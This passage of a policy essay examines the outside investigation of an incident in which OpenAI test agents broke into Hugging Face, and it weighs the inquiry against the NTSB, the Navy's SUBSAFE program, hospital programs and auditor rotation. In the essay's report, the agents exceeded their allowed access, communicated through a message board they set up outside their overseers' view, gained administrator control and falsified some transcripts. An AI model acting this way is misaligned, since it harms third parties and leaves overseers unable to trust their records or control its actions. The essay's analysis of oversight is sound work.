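The evidence was less secure than aircraft wreckage because agents could alter it. The investigators found small falsifications by agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and they could not rule out subtler changes that they had missed. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that held it, though the investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way. An organization could reduce this doubt by copying its records to a separate system as soon as an alert comes in.

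### Why the missed warnings fell outside the inquiry

OpenAI set the official period at June 26 to July 13, but nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day. The investigators had no mandate to confirm this. The period excluded all of May, when employees first saw the message board.

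Earlier dates alone would not have filled the gap. The alert of June 27, after which staff advised letting the evaluation continue, fell within the official period, as did the restart on July 7. But the seven agreed questions were about the models:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
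- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions, none of which concerned what employees knew or decided. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could study an agent's reasoning during the attack, but their job did not include asking the on-call staff to explain the decision they had made two weeks before it. Their report therefore can't establish whether habituation explains that June 27 decision. The *Columbia* board, by contrast, examined managers' decisions about foam as far back as the shuttle's first flight.

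There were practical reasons for the narrow scope. METR specializes in testing models, OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and other developers would benefit from learning quickly how the agents behaved. But OpenAI's management also had the most to lose from questions about staff decisions.

Outsiders later examined part of what the agreement had excluded. METR announced on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. This work helps show whether the monitoring is reliable, but it does not explain why people carried on after earlier warnings.

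### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone.

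The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This is useful to readers because the investigators could have withheld the statement if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap. But the statement covers only information important to their conclusions, which answer only the seven questions.

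In public comments, critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether the team comes back. One asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had made a broader objection in Fortune before the report appeared. They argued that the public knew about that summer's hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outside researchers later exposed the wiki episode. But Hugging Face was the victim and the researchers were volunteers, so neither case shows that anyone had a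 standing duty to look for such incidents.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge that METR relies on strong working relationships with developers and that they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation.

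The investigation set a good precedent for disclosure, because without it the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents did and why. But it is a weak model for a permanent system, because the next company can refuse. Critics sometimes overstate the problem of money. METR depends on donations and accepts no fees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, a developer that takes offense can deny METR access to its models and records, which donors cannot replace.

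| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The law requires one after every civil aircraft accident | OpenAI agreed to one |
| Who keeps the evidence | The board controls the wreckage and the tests on it | OpenAI kept the records and supplied copies |
| Scope | Whatever the board thinks bears on the cause, including the regulator's conduct | Seven questions about the models, within dates set by OpenAI |
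| Power to compel | The board can demand records and data | None |
| Editorial control | The board writes the analysis; companies may correct facts and submit their own findings | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Follow-up | The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations, and the board publishes the replies | OpenAI had no duty to reply |

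Most of these differences matter little while a company is cooperating, as OpenAI was, but they matter once it faces questions it does not want to answer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reported that a company spokesperson responded by pointing to OpenAI's own investigation and report. Later that month, Hawley invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify before his subcommittee. Hawley said Altman declined, according to Liu's (2026) *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

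A court may be able to demand more. Liu also reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but the court could decide whether OpenAI broke the law without finding out why staff let the evaluation continue.

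### METR's plan for fuller investigations

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating cases in which AI agents act against human intentions. Companies would log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

The Decoder divides METR's questions into two groups. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

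The OpenAI inquiry was one of these narrower investigations. Six of its seven questions closely matched METR's, but it did not cover whether the agents would have gone further, how training had produced their behavior, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The investigators also had much less access than METR had proposed.

| Access that METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
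| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13 |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and observe how behavior changes | Outside the agreed scope |

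The last two rows bear on whether the July behavior was new. If similar incidents had been common in training, staff might have seen them often enough to regard them as normal. But METR's proposal focuses mainly on why a model misbehaved, while an accident board would give equal attention to how people responded. Investigators could use METR's proposed staff interviews to study those responses, if the company let them ask about decisions as well as data.

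METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident to Hawley's subcommittee on September 30. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what advanced models can do, how well safeguards work and which incidents occur. He also warned that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

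Several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. Painter's proposal would only partly solve this, because a company can publish only the incidents its staff have recognized. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and June without treating it as a reason to stop.

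### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The terms were broader than those at OpenAI, where investigators had only limited access to earlier records. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, in The Straits Times, reported that METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, so Anthropic could end the investigation at that point even if METR wanted more time.

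Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing for METR, which suggests that an outside request can make a company search its files more carefully even before an investigator reads them. But METR had listed no report on the incidents by November 23, almost three weeks past the eight-week mark after the announcement. The two sides may simply have extended the work.

METR did publish a different report about Anthropic on November 5, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work was separate from the incident investigation. The report shows that METR could contradict the company in public, although readers could not fully check its reasons. According to KSL, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring",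 but said that redactions had limited how precisely it could report its own estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

### Proposals for a public board

Two bills in Congress would make such investigations less dependent on a company's consent. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one of them, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. The board would be established by law, like the NTSB, and would not regulate companies. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would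 confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

Markey's board would investigate major incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an attack on a private repository of AI software would qualify. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May would probably have been a near miss at most. The bill would create a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near misses, open to individuals as well as organizations. An employee who thought managers were ignoring a danger could report it directly. The staff of the Washington control tower might have used such an option. But there are so few leading AI developers that people in the industry might easily guess where a report came from.

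Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on November 18. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill would place a board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, which critics said the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. But, like the early NTSB, the new board might have to investigate the agency that housed it. A majority of members would also have to approve each investigation, so a board that had grown used to a certain kind of incident could decline to investigate another.

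As of late November, Congress had passed neither bill.

A board also needs to hear about incidents in time. In 2025, Alejandro Ortega proposed a mandatory reporting regime with three phases. Developers would define beforehand what counts as an incident, then report any incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then help revise the developers' safety and security procedures.

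At OpenAI, the definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more than the deadline. The company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after its investigators discovered it, so a 24-hour limit from discovery would have changed little. If the definition had included unauthorized communication between agents, OpenAI would have had to report the June 27 alert by June 28, 13 days before the break-in began. Ortega designed his regime for AI systems already in use, so lawmakers would have to extend it to internal testing.

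Congress could easily leave internal tests out of incident-reporting rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so it might not have counted. Lawmakers could cover such cases by defining an incident by what an agent does, such as entering someone else's computer system without permission, wherever the activity began.

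## Preoccupation with failure: the US Navy's submarine safety program and hospitals

A duty to report incidents achieves little if nobody in the organization thinks they are worth reporting. Preoccupation with failure is a defense against this problem. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) use the term for constant attention to symptoms of malfunction, small errors that could spread, and gradual drift toward complacency.

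In their account, people can either normalize an odd event by explaining it as something familiar, or "anomalize" it by making it stand out as unfamiliar. The choice matters most at the start, when a problem is easier to fix but harder to see than it will be later. One of their examples is Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in September 2008. In 2003, its compliance staff reviewed 270 loans from a subsidiary that lent to risky borrowers, and judged 40 percent of them unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank kept pushing such loans.

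The example illustrates the principle but is poor evidence that it works, because Weick and Sutcliffe chose the warning signs after the bank had collapsed.

### The original studies

The idea grew out of research that Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they chose three operations in which a single serious error might be catastrophic: the Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They relied on close observation because interviews and questionnaires work only if researchers already know roughly what to ask.

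The researchers found that in emergencies, decisions moved to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. On the carriers, one crew member watched while another carried out a task, and critical information traveled through many channels. Weick, who joined the group early on, and Sutcliffe later condensed such findings into five principles: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to current operations, resilience and deference to expertise. They based these principles on their interpretation of case studies, without comparing the organizations with similar ones that had failed.

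Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes people who assume that each day will be a bad one, and says this attitude is hard to sustain. Since 1963, the US Navy has tried to sustain it among the people who build and maintain its submarines, using strict rules of evidence, divided authority and a yearly reminder of a disaster.

### How SUBSAFE works

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown. The Navy's best explanation, given to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), is that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks.

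The Navy sent *Thresher* back to sea despite evidence that many of its silver-brazed joints were substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. If the tested joints were a random sample, the total number of substandard joints was probably between 250 and 590.

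Less than two months after the loss, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that this narrow scope makes the extra rigor practical and easier for people to accept.

Within that scope, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. Examples include a signed welding record or a pressure test result. The Navy won't certify a submarine without such evidence, however skilled the worker or good the work. Estimates of the probability of failure don't count, because people usually can't verify them. Under this rule, *Thresher*'s roughly 2,850 untested joints would probably have kept it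 in port. The Navy's managers must prove that a submarine is safe, whereas at NASA, Morton Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

SUBSAFE also divides power among three offices:

- The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
- The technical authority sets the standards, and only its experts may approve a waiver.
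- The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits the other two.

Each office can stop a certification until the others resolve its concern. The Columbia board had this arrangement in mind when it told NASA to take the authority to grant waivers away from project managers.

Staff must report any significant breach of the requirements to headquarters within 24 hours, with its apparent cause and what they have done about it. Auditors visit each organization that does SUBSAFE work. An audit team usually has 20 to 30 members, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE sites. These outside members know the work but did not approve the decisions under review, and they take what they learn back to their own sites.

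Once a year, everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, attends training about *Thresher*. They watch a video about the loss and, according to Sullivan, listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. He explained the need for such reminders in a lecture reported by McKnight (2019) in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*. After a couple of generations, he said, the people in charge never experienced the tragedy, and they become complacent.

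### Complacency in the 1980s

This happened to SUBSAFE itself. In 1984, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of the program, and in 1985 it set up the independent safety and quality office. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and some SUBSAFE components failed. The Navy's chief engineer then asked a group of senior experts to review the whole program, and the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made their work more urgent. Sullivan testified that the review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than firm requirements.

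Before 1986, auditors examined individual submarines but not the organizations that built and supervised them. They had also come to assume that a second audit would find nothing new. In 1986, they began auditing every level of the program, including headquarters, every two years.

This is some of the best evidence in SUBSAFE's favor, because the Navy found threshold drift and responded before it lost a submarine. But it took more than 20 years, and the yearly training and the habit of worrying were not enough. The Navy found the drift through new audits by people with independent authority.

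### What the record of losses shows

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. *Engineering a Safer World* lists 15. In both accounts, the only loss after 1963 was USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. According to McKnight, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine as of March 2019.

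| Period | Losses outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1944 | 12 | One every 2.5 years |
| 1945 to June 1963 | 3, including *Thresher* | One every 6 years |
| June 1963 to March 2019 | 1, *Scorpion* | One in 56 years |

Starting the comparison in 1915 makes the program look more effective than it was, because losses had become much rarer before it began. If the risk of a loss had stayed the same from 1945 to 2019, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least three of the four losses fell before SUBSAFE. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the Navy started the program in response to the loss of *Thresher*, so counting that loss makes the earlier period look worse. Without *Thresher*, there would be about a 15 percent chance, at the same constant risk, that at least two of the other three losses fell in the earlier period.

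USS *Cochino* sank in 1949 after its batteries exploded, and USS *Stickleback* sank in 1958 after a collision. SUBSAFE doesn't aim to prevent battery fires or collisions, though it might have helped a damaged submarine surface. The Navy also replaced its diesel submarines with nuclear ones over the following decades, which changed the risks regardless of SUBSAFE.

*Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The head of the Navy, under Cold War pressure to return submarines to service quickly, had allowed a shorter overhaul that postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. *Scorpion* therefore lacked the improved emergency systems designed after *Thresher* sank. The most likely cause of the loss was an explosion of one of its own torpedoes, though some blame a Soviet attack. Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

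The sinking is therefore weak evidence about the inspections but good evidence that senior officials could waive them. It also shows a problem with the claim that no certified submarine has been lost. A navy that postpones inspections on some submarines and then leaves those submarines out of the count will look safer than it is.

A more direct test came in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain. One crew member died, but the pressure hull and the emergency surfacing system, both of which SUBSAFE certifies, worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. The case supports the program but doesn't prove that it saved the submarine, because nobody knows whether an uncertified submarine of the same design would have survived.

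### Perrow's and Sagan's objections

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organization could manage the most dangerous technologies safely. He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion about Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". If he was right, alert staff can catch small failures they recognize but will still miss the unexpected combination that causes a disaster.

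The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons, where he had expected the evidence to favor the optimists. Instead he found near accidents that only luck had kept from becoming catastrophes. He concluded that organizations find it harder to learn because strict discipline can lead people to hide mistakes and because groups within an organization have conflicting interests.

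*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) also recounts Sagan's objection that backup systems add complexity. In the 1960s, for example, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its missile-warning radar in Greenland so that the crew could confirm whether the radar had been attacked. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

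La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that organizations could eliminate accidents. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarizes the puzzle as why some organizations were far more reliable than theory predicted. La Porte's reply answers part of the criticism, since an organization can have fewer accidents than its peers and still have one eventually. A lower accident rate would be valuable for the problem of habituation even if Perrow was right that it can never reach zero.

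The reply does not solve the problem of selection. Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field still start by choosing organizations they believe are reliable. Suppose 100 organizations each have a 2 percent chance of a major accident every year. After 20 years, about 67 will have had no major accident, through luck alone. A researcher who studied only those 67 could find many shared habits that had nothing to do with safety. Roberts cites a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, as a failure of reliability. Pacific Gas and Electric, the company responsible, also ran the Diablo Canyon plant. She notes that the original project studied parts of organizations, which did not necessarily represent the whole organizations.

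Leveson and colleagues add that the field confuses reliability with safety. A carrier that cancels flights in bad weather is less reliable but safer. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) extends the criticism to the field's usefulness for complex, high-risk systems. Yet Leveson greatly admires SUBSAFE and reports that its members credit a "chronic uneasiness" for part of its success. The difference is that SUBSAFE gives worried people rules and the authority to enforce them. A program that copies only the worry leaves out the rules and authority, which have the clearest record of correcting drift.

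### High-reliability programs in hospitals

Many hospitals have adopted the language of high reliability, usually through staff training, safety meetings and campaigns to encourage reporting. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the largest integrated health system in the United States, began a system-wide program in 2019. That year, a review by Department of Veterans Affairs researchers, led by Stephanie Veazie, found that hospital programs lasting at least two years were associated with fewer serious safety events. It rated the evidence as weak because only one before-and-after study had examined each program.

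Such studies have the same flaw as the comparison of submarine losses. A hospital may start a program after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whatever it does. Hospital staff also often decide which events count as serious, so the number of serious events can fall because staff have become more lenient.

A larger study had a comparison group, although it tested teamwork training rather than a full high-reliability program. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported on surgery at 108 Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Staff at 74 had learned aviation-style methods, such as briefings before an operation and speaking up about concerns. Staff at the other 34 had not yet had the training.

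| | Deaths per 1,000 procedures before | Deaths per 1,000 procedures after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | Down 18% |
| Hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | Down 7% |

The trained hospitals improved more, but they started with a higher death rate and only caught up with the others, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The difference remained when the researchers matched hospitals with similar characteristics, which makes a real benefit more likely. But the study was not a randomized trial, and the training gave staff specific things to do before an operation, so the result doesn't show that a general campaign to worry more about failure would save lives.

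SUBSAFE would be hard to copy in a hospital. The Navy can keep a submarine in port until it has evidence about every critical part, but an emergency department can't turn patients away until its records are complete. Hospital staff also tend to fix the many small problems that come up each shift without reporting them. If managers ask for more reports but don't give staff time to write them or anyone the power to act on them, little will change. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO" (high-reliability organization) has become a marketing label. She quotes Weick's warning that an organization may then think it has earned the title and can move on to other things.

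### Counterparts at AI developers

AI developers have versions of several SUBSAFE parts, but most are less strict.

| SUBSAFE | Closest counterpart at an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The few severe risks covered by frontier safety frameworks | Thresholds for capability may not cover an agent's misbehavior |
| Written requirements | The frameworks themselves | Terms such as "hardened" have no stated test |
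| Objective quality evidence | Test results in system cards | OpenAI did not state what result would have blocked Astra's release |
| Independent technical authority | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's group only advises, and Anthropic's officer normally decides together with the chief executive |
| Report to headquarters within 24 hours | OpenAI's new escalation rules | OpenAI was still defining its severity levels in August 2026 |

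The Navy and Anthropic have both revised their rules often. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in its first 11 years, or about 3.4 times a year. Anthropic revised its policy about 2.8 times a year between September 2023 and July 2026. The frequency matters less than whether a revision keeps the requirement firm and who approves it. At the Navy, program managers sit on the group that approves policy changes, but they share that role with senior officials who have technical and safety responsibilities.

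The reporting rule might have helped at OpenAI. If OpenAI had required on-call staff to send leaders an account of the June 27 alert within a day, the leaders would have known about the agents' message board more than a week before cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. In his lecture, Sullivan also warned against fixing one fault after a near miss and ignoring the other four or five in the chain. OpenAI made this mistake on July 5, when it repaired the package store but left the communication between agents alone.

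The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The dispute concerns who has authority over safety. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. She is concerned that no single team now considers all these risks together.

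Dividing the work by subject is not necessarily a weakness. The Navy's technical authority also assigns each area to an expert, who sets its standards and answers for the decisions. But a separate office oversees SUBSAFE as a whole and audits the experts. Jain could fill part of that role at OpenAI if she receives all the evidence and can order changes, but she could not independently audit safety work that she manages.

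Staff turnover makes this harder. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including safety leader Johannes Heidecke. Sullivan described memories of a disaster fading over a couple of generations of managers, but an AI developer could lose them much sooner. Yearly training on the Hugging Face attack would be cheap. It should cover the decision to continue after the June 27 alert, since staff are more likely to face a choice like that than an attack in progress.

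Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that better technical controls are not enough. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want organizational changes so that companies actually use them. They propose standards for organizational governance as a key way to move companies away from a culture of "move fast and break things". They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions on their own.

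SUBSAFE supports the argument that organization matters, but the Navy has an advantage that a standards body would lack. It pays for its submarines, writes the safety requirements into the contracts and can refuse to send a submarine to sea. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether its model is ready for release.

The content of a standard would matter as much as who enforces it. If a standard required only that each company have a team for catastrophic risks, OpenAI could say it complied both before and after July. A standard based on SUBSAFE would give someone not responsible for the product schedule the power to stop a release. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves that decision to the company's leadership.

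## Rotating auditors and embedded AI evaluators

SUBSAFE audit teams draw most of their members from other sites, which gives them distance from the site they audit. An outside reviewer who stays with one organization for years can lose that distance, a problem known as the familiarity threat. The usual remedy is to replace reviewers on a schedule.

Rotation does much less about financial dependence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Any new partner at Andersen would have had the same $52 million in fees to lose by upsetting Enron. Enron collapsed in late 2001. Andersen's lead partner there, David Duncan, had held the job only since 1997, so the five-year limit that Congress passed in response would not have removed him before the collapse.

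### Rotation rules for company auditors

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews that work must both rotate off after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The Act addresses financial dependence separately, by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and by having independent directors, rather than managers, hire and pay them.

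The European Union went further in a 2014 regulation that also limits how long the audit firm can stay. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firms after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints joint auditors.

American regulators considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but dropped the idea. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office reported that nearly all of the largest audit firms expected a new auditor's first year to cost over 20 percent more than later years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, raised the idea again in 2011, and most of the hundreds of replies opposed it. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the project in 2014.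 It later required auditors to state in their reports when they began working for the client, so investors can at least see how long the relationship has lasted.

The firms that predicted high costs stood to lose clients. Research on actual rotations gives them some support.

### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied partner rotation in China, which limits partners to five years with a client. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require in a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the last year came before the new partner arrived, which suggests that partners are more careful when they know a successor will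 read their files. But the improvement was concentrated around the handover, so a company on a five-year cycle would get the extra scrutiny in about two years out of five.

Changing the whole firm has greater drawbacks. In 1975, Italy began requiring a change at least every nine years. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), found that incoming firms worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in the first year and charged about 16 percent less. They later raised fees by more than enough to recover the discount. The quality of reported earnings, which researchers estimate from patterns in the accounts, was lower in a new firm's first three years than later in its term.

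In a separate Italian study, Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors were most cautious in the last three of their nine years, when they had no renewal to win. A fixed end date can therefore slightly reduce an auditor's financial dependence on the client, although the next firm starts with two renewals to win.

American studies also point to trouble early in an audit firm's tenure. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years, with no evidence that it was more likely after a long tenure. But American companies choose when to change auditors, and a company with something to hide has more reason to do so, which weakens these results as evidence against rotation. Italian companies could not choose the timing, so Italy offers better evidence that lost knowledge does harm.

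A simple model combines the effects of learning and familiarity. Suppose a new reviewer catches 50 percent of serious problems in the first year, while still learning the organization, and 80 percent in the second. Each year after that, familiarity lowers the rate by 5 percentage points in one case and 15 in the other.

| Reviewer replaced every | Average caught, slow loss of alertness | Average caught, fast loss of alertness |
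|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 65% | 65% |
| 3 years | 68% | 65% |
| 4 years | 69% | 61% |
| 5 years | 68% | 56% |
| 7 years | 65% | 44% |

The best time to replace a reviewer is when the rate expected for the coming year falls below the average so far. If loss is slow, that happens after four years, though three or five would be almost as good. If it is fast, five years is clearly too long. The right interval therefore depends on how quickly reviewers learn and how quickly they get used to what they see. Nobody has good estimates of either for people who review AI developers.

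### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reviewer independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

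About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest drop relative to the usual spread between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants.

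Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Neither lack of skill nor a general loss of alertness can therefore explain the false readings. Replacing one auditor with another whom the plant also chose and paid would probably have changed little.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Back-checks alone might have kept auditors honest, or they might have failed if plants could still fire an auditor for a bad reading. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, which gave plants a reason to respond to truthful reports. Pollution readings are also easier to check than judgments about AI safety, because a second engineer can remeasure the same chimney, while two careful people may disagree about whether a model is safe.

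### Inspectors and examiners who work on site

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site every day, much as embedded AI evaluators do. The NRC has limited their stay at one plant to seven years so that they remain objective. A plant pays fees to the agency but can't choose, pay or dismiss its inspector. The arrangement therefore guards against both long familiarity and pressure from the plant, but it doesn't guarantee that problems are addressed. The Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors when it restarted in 2000 with boric acid on its reactor head.

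Familiarity may also set in long before a seven-year limit takes effect. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside the largest banks. One person he interviewed said that capture, in which supervisors adopt the outlook of those they supervise, had begun within three weeks on the job. This is a single anecdote, but it comes from bank supervision, the profession Anthropic now cites as its model.

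### The September pledges

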